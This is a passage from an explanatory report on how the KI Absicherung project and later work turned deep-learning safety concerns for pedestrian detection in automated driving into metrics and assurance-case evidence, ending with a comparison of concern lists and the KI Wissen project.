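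Willers and colleagues conclude that common metrics make the network look less safe than it is. This is true in their example, but an average can also make a network look safer than it is. Suppose a test set contains 1,000 people, 200 of them close enough to matter for braking. Detectors A and B each miss 100 people, so both have a recall of 90 per cent. A finds all 200 people nearby, but B finds only half of them. Recall therefore understates A's safety and badly overstates B's.

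### Weighting by relevance

MA-9, the mitigation for SC-9, is to evaluate performance with respect to safety. Willers and colleagues argue that no detector will find everybody, so the safety argument should focus on the people relevant to the system. They would also accept a miss if low confidence warns the car that the network may be wrong, though this works only if the confidence values are reliable.

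One way to put the idea into numbers is to give each person a weight:

weighted recall = total weight of the people found ÷ total weight of all people

If each nearby person counts 1 and each distant person 0.1, the total weight in the example is 280. Detector A then scores 96 per cent and B 64 per cent. With a weight of 0.5 for distant people, the scores are 92 and 83 per cent. A still scores higher, but B now looks almost acceptable, so the team has to justify its weights as well as its detector. Willers and colleagues make a similar point about thresholds, which often nobody can derive analytically. They wanted standards bodies to collect experience and agree on suitable values.

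Distance is the simplest basis for a weight. Lyssenko et al. (2021), in *From Evaluation to Verification*, placed pedestrians at different distances in the driving simulator CARLA and found that the overlap between predicted and correct areas fell roughly linearly with distance. They proposed a first relevance metric that accounts for distance. Geometry explains part of such a decline in overlap. A sideways error of two pixels reduces the IoU to 0.96 for a box 100 pixels wide and to 0.67 for a box 10 pixels wide. A fixed IoU requirement is therefore much harder to meet for distant people.

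But the nearest person isn't always the one in most danger. Time-to-collision is the distance between the car and the person divided by the speed at which they approach each other. Someone 10 metres ahead of a car moving at 5 km/h has about 7 seconds, while someone 25 metres ahead of a car moving at 50 km/h has 1.8 seconds.

In *Towards Safety-Aware Pedestrian Detection in Autonomous Systems*, Lyssenko, Gladisch and colleagues (2022) combined such threat metrics with the usual detection metrics. They first calculated where the people and vehicles in a scene could move next, given uncertainty about their intentions. For example, a pedestrian walking at 1.5 metres per second could be anywhere within 3 metres after two seconds, possibly in the car's path. They then took the worst-case threat from these possibilities and compared it with what the detector had found.

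They tested the method with the detector RetinaNet on the real driving dataset Argoverse. Even time-to-collision, a rather simple metric, was enough to identify potentially dangerous encounters in which the detector had failed. Two networks with similar ordinary performance also differed significantly in their number of critical scenarios. This is stronger evidence than the invented detectors A and B that detectors with similar average performance can pose different risks.

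### Misses in consecutive frames

Willers and colleagues also want metrics to account for consecutive misses, which an average miss rate can hide. Suppose two detectors each miss a pedestrian in 10 per cent of frames. If one detector's misses are independent, its chance of missing her in five particular frames in a row is 0.1⁵, or 1 in 100,000. If the other has an 80 per cent chance of missing her again in the frame after a miss, its chance is 0.1 × 0.8⁴, or about 1 in 24.

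The stopping distance can set a limit on how many consecutive frames a detector may miss. A car travelling at 30 km/h needs 8.5 metres to stop. If a pedestrian is 12 metres ahead, the car can travel another 3.5 metres before it must begin to stop, which takes 0.42 seconds, or about eight frames at 20 frames a second. Eight missed frames are therefore just tolerable at that distance, but at 9 metres even two would be too many. A metric could count only the runs of missed frames that exceed this limit.

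In the Argoverse test, some of the dangerous failures remained even after Lyssenko and colleagues passed the detections to tracking software.

### Ranking 44 detectors by the people who matter

The project also funded a larger comparison on single images, *Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection* (Feifel, Franke and colleagues, 2025). The researchers first presented it at a workshop in 2022, so its detectors are older than the publication date suggests. They trained four designs 11 times each on CityPersons, a set of real street scenes.

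Researchers normally compare detectors on the "reasonable" part of this dataset, which includes people at least 50 pixels tall and at least 65 per cent visible. Feifel and colleagues found that distant people dominate this part and that it leaves out some people directly in front of the car. They defined a foreground group using the braking distance at 30 km/h. They arrived at 22 metres, compared with the 8.5 metres calculated above, mainly because they assumed a slippery road, but also because they added 6 metres for a safety margin and the front of the car. An adult at 22 metres is about 190 pixels tall in these images, so the foreground group included everyone who was at least that tall and clearly visible.

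They also distinguished between kinds of false alarms. A second box around a real pedestrian does little harm, but a "ghost detection" with no pedestrian nearby can make the car brake unnecessarily.

The table shows the log-average miss rate in per cent, where lower is better. This is the geometric mean of the miss rates at nine settings that allow between 0.01 and 1 false alarms per image. In the last column, the same limits apply to ghost detections instead of false alarms. Each value is the mean of 11 training runs.

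| Design | Reasonable subset | Foreground | Foreground, ghosts only |
|---|---|---|---|
| FPN-ResNet-50 | 11.6 | 4.5 | 1.9 |
| CSP-ResNet-50 | 11.0 | 5.2 | 2.2 |
| MDLA-UP-34 | 10.5 | 4.7 | 2.8 |
| BGC-HRNet-w32 | 9.1 | 3.8 | 1.6 |

The same design ranks first in every column, but FPN-ResNet-50 rises from last place to second and MDLA-UP-34 falls from second place to last. In the last column, the 95% confidence intervals of FPN-ResNet-50 and BGC-HRNet-w32 overlap considerably, so the usual score exaggerates the difference between them for nearby people.

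Feifel and colleagues then lowered each detector's confidence threshold until it missed as few foreground people as possible. Of the 44 detectors, 37 found all 348 people, and the other seven each missed one (0.29 per cent). But even the detector with the fewest ghosts at this setting produced 0.48 per image. At 20 images a second, the rest of the system would have to reject almost ten ghosts a second.

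Finding all 348 people is also weaker evidence than it seems. Even if they were an independent sample, this would only show, with 95% confidence, that the miss rate is below about 0.9 per cent. And the researchers used the same images to choose each network's final version and threshold, the kind of reuse described as a safety concern in SC-7.

The definition of the foreground also excludes some nearby pedestrians. It uses a person's height in the image as a proxy for distance and assumes the person is 1.7 metres tall. A 1.1-metre child would reach 190 pixels only within about 14 metres, so one 18 metres away would count as background despite being inside the braking distance. Largely hidden people, such as a child stepping out from behind a parked van, fall into separate groups. Feifel and colleagues expect depth information to improve the classification.

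They attribute the changed ranking to training that does not focus on safety. They had kept the version of each network that scored best on the reasonable subset, so they may have discarded a version that was better at finding nearby people. *A Safety-Adapted Loss for Pedestrian Detection in Automated Driving* (2024) applies the idea to training instead of evaluation, so that a larger penalty for dangerous misses can influence what the network learns.

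## How did the project turn concerns into evidence for a safety argument?

A miss rate or a heatmap becomes evidence only when it is linked to a specific claim about the car. *An Integrated Approach to a Safety Argumentation for AI-Based Perception Functions* (Mock, Scholz and colleagues, 2021) describes how the project intended to make that link. The approach is risk-based, and engineers start with the harm the car could cause and work down to the detector. Test results then support the argument at its lowest level.

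### From a hazard to an assurance case

Hüger shows the approach as a diagram, which he credits to Mock and colleagues. For an emergency brake, with invented examples, the steps are:

1. Engineers specify the function, the system architecture and the ODD.
2. They look for hazards, such as a car that keeps moving towards a pedestrian, and assess the risks.
3. They turn each hazard into a safety goal, for example that the car brakes in time for people in its path.
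4. They derive requirements for the detector, such as finding everybody within the braking distance.
5. They use the safety concerns to ask what could stop the detector from meeting a requirement. Brittleness in rain is one possibility.
6. They choose measures against the concern and metrics to show whether the measures work.
7. They enter the results as evidence in a GSN diagram, which links them to the requirement and the goal.

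The measures in step 6 can concern the data, the network, the testing or the architecture around the network.

For the early steps, the partners used system-theoretic process analysis (STPA) to find control commands that would be unsafe in a given situation. According to Nagel, the central one was a failure to brake when a pedestrian is in the critical zone for the car's current speed. The partners then looked for "loss scenarios", the ways this could happen, and derived safety requirements for the detector from them. Valeo proposed splitting these requirements into "atomic aspects", each with a single, concrete safety property, so that engineers could attach a metric to each.

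In mid-2020, Valeo had to collect metrics for requirements that existed only in draft, so it started with a set from a paper by Lydia Gauerhof of Bosch. In the project's last six months, the partners still had to settle how the requirements related to the safety concerns. Valeo proposed recording, for each loss scenario, the causal factors (including safety concerns), triggering event, possible consequences and resulting requirement. A detector that meets the requirement avoids the scenario, which also mitigates the concern.

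This method gives every concern a place in the argument, but the partners had little time left to try it out. It also can't show that the list of concerns is complete. If nobody has thought of a weakness, no scenario will cover it and the diagram will have no visible gap.

### Four insufficiencies and the evidence for each

In the Continental paper, Schwalbe, Knie and colleagues had already proposed a template for the part of the safety argument that deals with the network. It starts from four insufficiencies of DNNs: their black-box nature, simple performance issues, incorrect internal logic and instability. Its top claim is that the risk from these insufficiencies is low enough, which it breaks down into safety requirements.

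For a performance issue, a requirement might be that the detector finds pedestrians in images it has not seen before. For instability, it might be that the detector still finds them when the image is slightly blurred. Internal logic is harder to test because a detector can give the right answer for a bad reason. Engineers could check, for example, that the network's internal representation reflects features that matter for the task, such as eyes, and does not depend on irrelevant ones, such as body height (Schwalbe's 2022 doctoral thesis, *Concept Embedding Analysis Based Methods for the Safety Assurance*).

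The thesis also sorts methods by whether they improve the network, prove a property or reduce the risk at system level. For motion blur, training on altered images belongs to the first group, a test on blurred images to the second and a LiDAR check to the third. A safety argument has to keep these groups apart, because a record of the training shows only that the team tried to make the detector robust, and the test is needed to show whether it succeeded.

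Schwalbe, Knie and colleagues stress that an argument about a DNN needs diverse evidence. A template helps because engineers can compare its requirements with the available methods and see which requirements no method covers. Schwalbe found such a gap in quantitative methods for checking common-sense requirements, and she tried to fill it with her work on fuzzy logic.

### The evidence workstreams

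Machine learning experts knew how to change a network but not necessarily what a safety argument needed, and safety engineers had the opposite problem. The project therefore set up "evidence workstreams". In Hüger's slides, a method developer works with a "safety buddy" and a "test buddy" to produce a metric, a test strategy and a "mini-GSN" (a small argument for one mechanism).

Burton, Hellert and colleagues (2022) describe the procedure in more detail and add a data engineer to the team. The team starts with a catalogue of measures and ranks those available for each insufficiency. The test engineer designs a test of a measure's effectiveness, while the method developer and the safety engineer choose the metric. The data engineer checks whether there are enough suitable images for a statistically significant result. The method developer then runs the test, and the safety engineer decides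 whether the result is valid evidence.

If a measure does not work, the team can combine it with others or try the next one from the catalogue. It can also change the requirements or the system architecture, for instance by adding a component to handle the remaining errors.

Developers who test their own methods have an interest in a good result, so much depends on the safety engineer's review. With repeated attempts, a useless measure can also pass by luck, as described in SC-7, so the team would need to confirm any passing measure on fresh test images.

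### A pedestrian detector from claim to evidence

Burton and colleagues illustrate the argument with a detector that draws 2D boxes around pedestrians. They begin with a safety contract, which lists the detector's guarantees and the assumptions about the rest of the car. They assume that engineers know the quality of the camera signal and that a later component checks the detections over time and compares them with radar and LiDAR.

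The contract needs a number for checking whether the detector keeps its guarantee. One such number is the remaining accuracy rate, which is the share of cases in which the detector is both correct and confident, for example with a confidence above 0.7. In the example given, this rate is 95 per cent and the remaining errors are spread equally across all scenarios.

A hypothetical example shows why the criterion has two parts. Of 1,000 pedestrians, a detector finds 955 with high confidence and 25 with low confidence, and misses 20. Its high-confidence detection rate is 95.5 per cent, which satisfies the first part. But if 30 of the other 45 pedestrians are among the 100 photographed at night, the rate is 98.3 per cent by day and only 70 per cent at night, so the detector fails the second part.

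The figure of 95 per cent, which sounds low for a safety function, makes sense only together with the later component. If that component misses one in 100 of the 45 cases, the combined failure rate is about 1 in 2,200. If heavy snow affects the LiDAR as well and the component misses one in five, the rate is about 1 in 110. The criterion for the detector therefore depends on how often both parts fail together, which a test of the detector alone can't measure.

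Burton and colleagues distinguish four categories of evidence for such a contract:

- Residual failure rates measure performance directly, for example the share of missed pedestrians.
- Evaluations of insufficiencies look for particular weaknesses, such as brittleness or poor generalisation.
- Evidence on design-time controls shows whether measures during development worked.
- Evidence on operation-time controls does the same for measures in the moving car, such as a monitor for unfamiliar input.

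The researchers consider the first category of evidence, measured performance, too weak by itself because nobody can test enough images to estimate it reliably over all possible inputs. Evaluations of insufficiencies help engineers judge how far to trust the measured rate. If a detector is brittle, a good score on one set of images is weak evidence of how it will perform on slightly different ones. Engineers often can't measure the direct effect of design-time controls on performance, so they have to argue for that effect in words.

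In a second example, the researchers searched for a weakness by using an interactive analysis tool to plot each pedestrian's size in the image against the IoU of the prediction. Pedestrians who appeared larger generally had better scores, but some scored badly. When the researchers opened those images, several showed people on bicycles, so they hypothesised that the network was bad at recognising cyclists.

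Neither example shows every step from claim to result. The 95 per cent figure is part of a suggested wording for a criterion, and the point about cyclists is a hypothesis for further tests. In the chapter's robustness example, a network trained with AugMix segments an image with artificial rain. The pictures illustrate the effect but do not establish that the network is robust enough.

### Combining uncertain evidence

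Even when individual results are good, it is still unclear how strongly they support the top claim together. Valeo tried to calculate this with Dempster-Shafer theory, which describes support for a claim as an interval instead of a single probability. The width of the interval represents what the experts do not know. Nagel reports a trial of this method on a simplified argument about robustness, with two kinds of disturbance and two datasets for each.

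Experts first judged the sub-claims. The method then converted their judgements into numbers, combined them, and turned the result into a verdict on whether to accept the top claim, with a level of certainty for that verdict.

In an invented case, the experts assign 0.80 to "the detector withstands noise", 0.05 to the opposite and leave 0.15 undecided. The interval runs from 0.80 to 0.95. For blur, they choose 0.70, 0.10 and 0.20, which gives 0.70 to 0.90. If the top claim requires both and the judgements are independent, the limits multiply:

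lower limit = 0.80 × 0.70 = 0.56

upper limit = 0.95 × 0.90 ≈ 0.86

The combined interval is wider than either of the others, so the result shows the experts' doubts. But the inputs are opinions, and the two judgements are unlikely to be independent if the same people made them from tests on the same network. Someone also has to decide whether a lower limit of 0.56 is enough.

### How much mitigation is enough

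The lack of thresholds is the weakest point in the chain from concerns to evidence. Willers and colleagues conceded in 2020 that engineers often can't derive thresholds analytically. A team can show that a training method cut the performance loss on blurred images from 30 points to 18, but it can't calculate whether an 18-point loss is safe.

The standards do not give the values either. ISO 26262 does not use failure rates for software and instead recommends development methods based on the level of risk. ISO 21448 requires quantitative acceptance criteria, but Burton and colleagues point out that engineers have to define these for their own system.

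Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues at Fraunhofer IESE, with funding from other projects, proposed a way around the problem in *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (2022). They build on their earlier suggestion to divide the assurance case into two branches. One branch shows that the AI component meets a numerical safety target. The other shows that the risk is as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP), meaning that further improvements would cost far more than they are worth.

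Each branch covers a weakness of the other. A poor detector might be the best anyone can build at a reasonable cost, but it would still fail the target. A target can also be lenient, for example for a warning system that only adds to existing protection. ALARP then requires the team to make cheap improvements even after meeting the target.

This also reduces the number of thresholds. Training improvements do not need their own thresholds in the numerical branch, because their effect should appear in the final test. In the ALARP branch, the team has to show that more work on them would bring too little benefit.

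Kläs and colleagues use stop signs in Germany to show how the numerical branch works. Software always gives the same output for the same input and internal state, so the probability describes how often the car meets an input that exposes a fault. They set the highest acceptable probability of an unannounced miss at 0.002 and require 99.99 per cent confidence. In a test on 100,000 images of stop signs, the component must miss fewer than 149 to meet this requirement. A miss rate of 0.002 would produce 200 misses on average, and the limit is lower to allow for chance variation in the test.

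They then add conditions outside the test:

unsafe probability ≤ f × (1 − o − d) + o × (1 − g)

Here f is the test's upper limit on the failure rate, and o is the share of use outside the intended conditions, where the formula assumes the component always fails. The car detects a share d of the failures within the intended conditions and a share g of the use outside them. The table shows the highest f that meets the target. In the last column, 0.1 per cent of the test labels are wrong, and each wrong label may hide a miss.

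| Included in the argument | Highest f, perfect labels | Highest f, 0.1% wrong labels |
|---|---|---|
| Test only | 0.0020 | 0.0010 |
| Plus 0.05% use outside the intended conditions | 0.0015 | 0.0005 |
| Plus a monitor that detects 30% of failures | 0.0021 | 0.0011 |
| Plus a GPS check for leaving Germany | 0.0025 | 0.0015 |

One wrong label in 1,000 uses up half of the original allowance and reduces the limit in the first test from 149 misses to 64. The monitor detected 85 of about 200 failures, or 42.5 per cent, but with so few cases the team can count on only about 30 per cent at the required confidence level.

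Kläs and colleagues disagree with Burton and colleagues about monitors for unfamiliar images. Burton and colleagues would accept a test report showing how well such a monitor separates familiar from unfamiliar input. Kläs and colleagues recommend using these monitors but doubt that the calculation should include their detection rate. Nobody can measure that rate without a representative sample of everything outside the intended conditions, and no such sample exists. Their objection seems sound, because a monitor that recognises every image of fog in a test may still accept an image with a kind of glare that the testers did not include.

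Pedestrian detection would need much more data than the project's comparisons used. Even a detector with no misses would have to be tested on about 4,600 independent cases to support a miss-rate limit of 0.002 at 99.99 per cent confidence. The comparison of 44 detectors had 348 people in its foreground group.

The proposal also assumes that a target for the whole safety function already exists. Engineers could take it from a safety standard or from a rule such as positive risk balance, which requires an automated car to be safer than an average human driver. They would then use a fault tree to work out the detector's share. This is easier than explaining a miss inside the network, because the fault tree treats the detector as a single part with a measured failure rate. But the approach replaces many technical thresholds with one decision about acceptable risk, and engineers can't make that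 decision alone. Burton and colleagues likewise consider the decision an open challenge that depends on social acceptance and the law.

### What the project demonstrated

In her talk, Schwalbe describes the project's vision as making the safety of such AI functions "provable". The partners produced a method and parts of an example argument. They tried their mechanisms on research detectors, mostly with synthetic images, and did not release a system for the road. Nagel's report includes GSN diagrams for robustness to disturbances, the representativeness of a dataset and the workstream on brittleness, as well as an overview of the complete argument for the AI component.

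These diagrams show that engineers can arrange the concerns, measures and metrics as an assurance case, but not that the evidence is strong enough. Kläs and colleagues note that Mock and colleagues had not set out in detail how the evidence from the measures supports the safety argument. Burton and colleagues, writing near the end of the project, still call it an open question whether anyone can construct a convincing assurance case. They answer yes, provided that the system's design takes the network's weaknesses into account and engineers can determine the remaining failures with enough confidence.

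*The Missing Link*, a paper on safety cases for perception, identifies another problem with arguments about single components, which is that they don't connect the whole vehicle's safety requirements to the performance of one part. The paper proposes a template for making that connection. Valeo partly makes it by deriving requirements on the detector from a missed braking command, but the derivation relies on an assumed system architecture. A manufacturer would have to repeat it with the sensors, tracking software and brakes of its own car.

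## Why did the list grow from nine concerns to fourteen?

KI Absicherung ended in June 2022, but Bosch engineers kept revising the list. In September 2023, Abrecht and colleagues posted a version with fourteen concerns, which they published in an IEEE journal in 2024. Three of the five extra concerns come from splitting one old concern into four, and the other two are new.

The revision is a Bosch paper, not a result of the project. Two of the 2020 list's authors wrote it with two Bosch colleagues, Alexander Hirsch and Matthias Woehrle. They credit the changes to discussions with engineers and safety experts, but they don't say how many experts took part or describe a procedure for deciding what to add, so other researchers can't repeat the selection. The same is true of the 2020 list.

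### Where the extra concerns come from

Abrecht and colleagues sort the concerns into four categories by where each problem originates, to help companies assign each concern to the right people, such as system engineers, data engineers or testers.

| Category | Concern in the 2024 list | Origin in the 2020 list |
|---|---|---|
| Open-world context | Highly limited specifiability of the ODD | SC-1, split |
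| Open-world context | Insufficient coverage of the open-world ODD | SC-1, split |
| Open-world context | Distributional shift over time | SC-2, kept |
| Data and data set preparation | Leakage in the development cycle | SC-7, kept |
| Data and data set preparation | Insufficient labelling quality | SC-8, kept |
| Data and data set preparation | Susceptibility to data biases | SC-1, split |
| Data and data set preparation | Domain mismatch | SC-1, split |
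| DNN characteristics | Idiosyncrasies of the model building process | New |
| DNN characteristics | Uncertainty quantification challenges | SC-5, extended |
| DNN characteristics | Brittleness | SC-6, kept |
| DNN characteristics | Incomprehensibility | SC-3, kept |
| Analysis and evaluation | Misalignment of intention, specification and implementation | New |
| Analysis and evaluation | Safety-agnostic performance evaluation | SC-9, extended |
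| Analysis and evaluation | Unknown predictions for rare cases in the long tail | SC-4, kept |

SC-1, the concern that the data approximate the real world poorly, had covered several different problems. Wheelchair users, who are less common in traffic than people on foot, can illustrate all four of its successors:

- Specifiability: no description of the ODD can list every wheelchair, posture and kind of light.
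- Coverage: the dataset contains too few wheelchair users.
- Bias: the team adds more of them, which may change how well the network detects other people.
- Domain mismatch: the added images come from a simulator or a different camera.

Domain mismatch resembles distributional shift over time, since in both cases the network receives images unlike the development data. Abrecht and colleagues separate them because a team can choose its cameras and image processing but can't control how the world changes.

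The concern about confidence values now covers uncertainty estimates in general. Softmax treats the network's fixed list of categories as complete. If the only categories are pedestrian, vehicle and road, and a deer appears, the three probabilities still add up to 1, with none left for an unknown object. Abrecht and colleagues add that a network's uncertainty estimate is itself a prediction, so it can also fail on unfamiliar images.

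The concern about metrics now includes test sets that are too easy, for example because most of the people in them are large and fully visible. Rare cases, which Schwalbe put under data, are now under analysis and evaluation.

### The two new concerns

The concern called "idiosyncrasies of the model building process" covers the side effects of engineers' decisions when they train a network. Their choices of training images, loss and architecture can each introduce a weakness that later tests don't reveal. The 2020 list didn't cover the training process itself.

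The standard loss is a good example because it depends only on the probability of the correct label. If a network gives a pedestrian's pixel a probability of 0.1 for "person", the loss is 2.3 whether the network ranks "cyclist" or "road" highest, even though mistaking a pedestrian for road is much worse in automated driving.

Suppose a team tries to correct this by counting errors on people ten times. A simple calculation with two categories, "person" and "road", shows a possible side effect. If a certain kind of pixel belongs to a person with probability q, the weighted loss is lowest when the network outputs:

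p = 10q ÷ (10q + 1 − q)

With q = 0.1, p is about 0.53. The network would label all such pixels as "person", although nine in ten are road. It would miss fewer people, but its confidence values would be far too high and the car might brake needlessly.

Abrecht and colleagues accept that such decisions may be necessary but want engineers to justify them with evidence about possible negative effects. They cite research in which adversarial training made networks less robust to some ordinary disturbances.

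The other new concern is misalignment between what engineers want, what they specify and what the network does. Suppose a carmaker wants its detector to find everyone who might step into the road, but specifies only people who are less than half hidden. The specification then leaves out a child who is still mostly hidden as they emerge from behind a van. The network may also fail to meet the specification. For example, it may have learned to rely on the pavement under people's feet and so miss a fully visible man on the road.

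The second gap is hard to close because the network learns its behaviour in training and nobody writes it down. Two networks can achieve the same loss and have completely different weaknesses. Testing can't rule out such weaknesses because the test data are incomplete too.

Abrecht and colleagues concede that intentions and requirements arguably belong to systems and safety engineering. They include the concern to make those engineers work with machine learning specialists. The aim is sensible, but the concern is so broad that a team would struggle to tell when they had addressed it.

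### A narrower definition

Willers and colleagues accepted two kinds of concern: causes of functional insufficiencies and black-box-like properties that make safety hard to assess. Abrecht and colleagues define a concern only as a source of a functional insufficiency in the DNN. This definition matches the cause-and-effect model in ISO 21448, in which a triggering condition activates an insufficiency and leads to an "output insufficiency", such as a missed stop sign. Engineers who use that model can add the concerns at its start.

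Incomprehensibility doesn't fit the new definition well. Abrecht and colleagues list it because it limits the safety argument and leaves engineers mostly with statistical tests of a black box, but they removed the half of the 2020 definition that covered such limits. Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner (2026), in *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations*, likewise describe lack of explainability as not directly hazardous, although it makes safety harder to validate and attacks easier to hide.

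Opacity leaves more insufficiencies in the finished network, because engineers can't repair a weakness they can't find. This isn't enough to defend the new definition, since a tight deadline has the same effect and isn't a property of the DNN.

Several other concerns raise the same difficulty. If near-copies of training images leak into the test set, the score hides an existing weakness in the network. Leakage contributes to an insufficiency only if the team acts on the misleading score, for instance by choosing the worse of two networks. The list is right to include all these problems because they belong in an assurance case, but the 2020 definition describes the fourteen concerns better than the 2024 one.

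The list is less specific to neural networks than the paper's title, *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception*, suggests. Abrecht and colleagues say that the open-world and evaluation categories, which contain six of the fourteen concerns, apply to any component of an automated driving system. A detector with hand-written rules, for example, would also have to work in an operational design domain that nobody can fully specify. Including these concerns makes the list a better checklist, but a team can't use it to show how much risk comes from choosing a DNN.

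Abrecht and colleagues also grant that concerns may overlap, but they see no harm in this because one mitigation can then address several concerns. Drift detection, which looks for changes in the input, can help with both domain mismatch and shift over time. However, overlap is riskier when a company uses the categories to divide work between teams. Electric scooters could come under coverage, shift over time or rare cases, and each team might assume that another is dealing with them.

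### A list without mitigations

The 2024 paper no longer pairs concerns with mitigations, as the 2020 paper did. Abrecht and colleagues argue that different projects can share concerns because these follow from the application and the network's task, whereas a mitigation usually has to be adapted to a particular system and tested in it.

They also point out that concerns and remedies rarely match one to one. Adversarial training and sensor fusion can both help against a sticker that hides a stop sign from the network, and sensor fusion can also help with unsteady detections and with estimating uncertainty. Starting from the wrong output would not make it easier to choose a remedy. A network might miss the sign because of the sticker or because the sign has an unfamiliar design, and these causes need different remedies.

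The separation makes the list more durable. Researchers soon broke several of the defences against adversarial attacks that Willers and colleagues discussed, but brittleness is still a concern. A company can also keep the same list when it replaces one method with another.

But practitioners lose a starting point for finding mitigations. An engineer worried about label quality could find labelling guidelines in the 2020 grid. The new paper has only scattered suggestions, such as withholding a test set from developers or monitoring for unfamiliar input. The old grid also showed which concerns had only one mitigation, and there is no equivalent for the two new concerns.

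The argument for dropping the grid is only partly convincing, because a mitigation's relevance often doesn't depend on the system, even though its effectiveness does. For example, it makes sense for any detector to avoid having frames from the same video in both the training and test sets. The 2020 grid indicated only relevance, and Willers and colleagues warned that the approaches differed greatly in maturity.

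Abrecht and colleagues want developers of new mitigations to state which concerns each one addresses and to what extent. That could eventually produce a grid based on test results, which would be better than the old one, but someone would have to collect those results.

### What became of the project's additions

The project's list of twelve concerns included three that were not on the 2020 list: inadequate ODD specification, lack of algorithmic efficiency and insufficient plausibility. Abrecht and colleagues map their concerns only to the original nine, so matching any of them to these three requires interpretation.

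The concern about ODD specification has a clear successor in "highly limited specifiability", but the meaning has changed from an inadequate specification, which a team can correct, to a limit on what even the most careful team can specify.

Efficiency remains only as a point about latency under safety-agnostic performance evaluation. Abrecht and colleagues regard it as a property to evaluate rather than a separate category. This is odd under their own definition, because a network too large for the car's computer directly causes late outputs, which seems to make it a clearer source of insufficiency than incomprehensibility.

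Plausibility has no clear successor, possibly because an implausible output is a result rather than a source. If a detector reports a pedestrian floating above the road, the cause might be poor training data or brittleness. Abrecht and colleagues don't give this reason for plausibility in particular, but they say that the five insufficiencies of Sämann and colleagues describe missing properties of DNNs, while their own list describes underlying sources.

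The omission leaves common-sense checks, such as the rule that a head belongs to a person, without an obvious place. A team could put them under misalignment, since engineers expect common sense but rarely specify it. Pavlitska and colleagues keep plausibility as a separate limitation. They consider its effect on safety relatively low but see a higher security risk, because an attacker could place an oddly shaped object in the scene to mislead the car.

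### A link to generalisation theory

Other researchers have organised the same problems differently. Condurache's *A Safety View on Generalization for Machine Learning* starts from the nine concerns of 2020 and argues that most of them are about generalisation. He works at Bosch as well as the University of Lübeck, so this isn't a fully outside view.

He uses a classical result that limits a trained model's error rate on new data. In its simplest form, it is:

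error ≤ (ln C + ln(1/δ)) ÷ m

Here m is the number of training examples, C is the number of functions that training could choose from, and δ is the accepted risk that the training sample is misleading. The formula assumes that the chosen function makes no mistakes on the training data and that all examples are drawn independently from the same distribution as future data.

Condurache connects eight of the nine concerns to the factors in such bounds. Bad labels distort the measured training error. Poor separation of training and test data violates the independence assumption. Rare situations require more data and a more suitable sample. Brittleness depends partly on the complexity of the available functions. He finds no factor for incomprehensible behaviour and writes that "we can do little about it", which also suggests that this concern differs from the rest.

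The formula explains why the concerns are related, but it can't be used to certify a detector. With a million possible functions, 10,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the error limit is 0.17 per cent. A network with a million 8-bit weights has up to 2^8,000,000 possible settings. If each counts as a separate function, the same 10,000 examples give a limit of about 55,500 per cent, which is useless because an error rate can't exceed 100 per cent.

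Condurache therefore turns to more refined bounds that use an "effective" complexity, which depends on the data and the training method. Engineers can reduce this complexity with prior knowledge, for example by building in the rule that a rotated object is still the same object. He considers data even more important than design and proposes collecting it continuously with a fleet of cars. While people still drive the cars, engineers can compare the drivers' reactions with the AI's decisions and select the scenes where they differ.

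Abrecht and colleagues object that the problems come from the open world and evaluation as well as from design and training. Condurache's formulas also limit an average error, so a missed pedestrian 500 metres away counts the same as one in front of the car.

### Competing lists

In *A Practical Overview of Safety Concerns and Mitigation Methods* (2022), written before the Bosch revision, Bakhshi Germi and Rahtu of Tampere University criticise recent lists of concerns as either too vague to use in practice or too shallow to cover every problem. They direct the criticism about vagueness at lists for machine learning in general, so it applies only partly to the 2020 list, which was already specific to DNN-based perception.

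Their own list also has nine concerns: incomplete datasets, inadequate datasets, insufficient or noisy datasets, ill-matched architecture, unfitting metrics, incompatible benchmarks, black-box behaviour, defective hardware and a hostile environment. Unlike the 2024 Bosch list, it includes mitigations and their drawbacks, such as lower accuracy, high demands on time and resources, and the need for expert knowledge.

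The Tampere list included architecture a year before Bosch added the model building process, which supports Bosch's addition. Abrecht and colleagues leave defective hardware off the Bosch list because they assume an otherwise fault-free system.

*Deep Neural Classifiers in Safety-Critical Applications* (Bakhshi Germi, 2024) later reduced the nine concerns to eight by merging those on metrics and benchmarks. It assigns four to training, two to evaluation and two to use. The dissertation covers image classification, which Abrecht and colleagues exclude, so neither list can simply replace the other.

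In April 2026, Pavlitska and colleagues still found no common taxonomy of DNN limitations. They cite the three 2020 papers behind the project's list, but not the fourteen concerns, and use the five categories from Sämann and colleagues. For each category, they ask what accident it could cause and how an attacker could exploit it. Five broad categories suit this purpose better than fourteen concerns, because many of the fourteen would lead to the same accident. They based their risk ratings on their own judgement, not accident data, so the study doesn't test which list would help engineers find more hazards.

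## Did the list shape KI Wissen and ISO/PAS 8800?

The evidence that the list influenced later work is strongest for a project on driverless trains. It is weaker for ISO/PAS 8800, an international specification on AI safety in road vehicles, and weakest for KI Wissen, a sister project of KI Absicherung.

The best evidence that the list influenced later work is a statement from the people who supposedly used it. There is such evidence for KI Absicherung itself, because Hüger's slides for the project name the Bosch paper as one of their sources. Other kinds of evidence are weaker. An announcement that results will go to a committee shows only that somebody planned to send them. Engineers who say their work inspired a standard may know this firsthand, but they also benefit from saying it. Similar wording is useful evidence if the wording is unusual, and a citation is usually better, although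 people also cite work they don't use.

### KI Wissen

KI Wissen ("AI knowledge") and KI Absicherung were two of the four projects in the "AI family" of the German car industry association, VDA. Continental led KI Wissen, which ran from January 2021 to December 2023 with 17.4 million euros in funding. *Projekt 01 Autonomes Fahren KI Wissen* (2023), a short project profile, lists 15 partners, while Fraunhofer FOKUS's *KI Wissen* gives 16. Eight of the 15 had also joined KI Absicherung: Continental, Bosch, Valeo, EFS, Fraunhofer IAIS and the research centres DFKI, DLR and FZI. The two projects overlapped for 18 months, so ideas could easily have passed between them.

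The partners wanted to add human knowledge to networks that otherwise learn only from data. According to *KI Wissen*, a page by fortiss, one of the research institutes involved, this was meant to improve the functions' quality, data efficiency, plausibility and safeguarding. fortiss' *Case study KI Wissen* describes a lack of data from safety-critical situations as the main problem. Its *Knowledge as the key to the future of autonomous driving* names three areas of work: integration, extraction and conformance. Roughly, these mean putting knowledge into a network, finding out what it has learned, and checking whether its outputs follow known rules.

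One kind of knowledge was traffic law. Fraunhofer FOKUS worked on turning road traffic regulations into a form that computers can process and combining them with machine learning models. Physics is another possible source. A simple way to use either is to add a penalty to the training loss:

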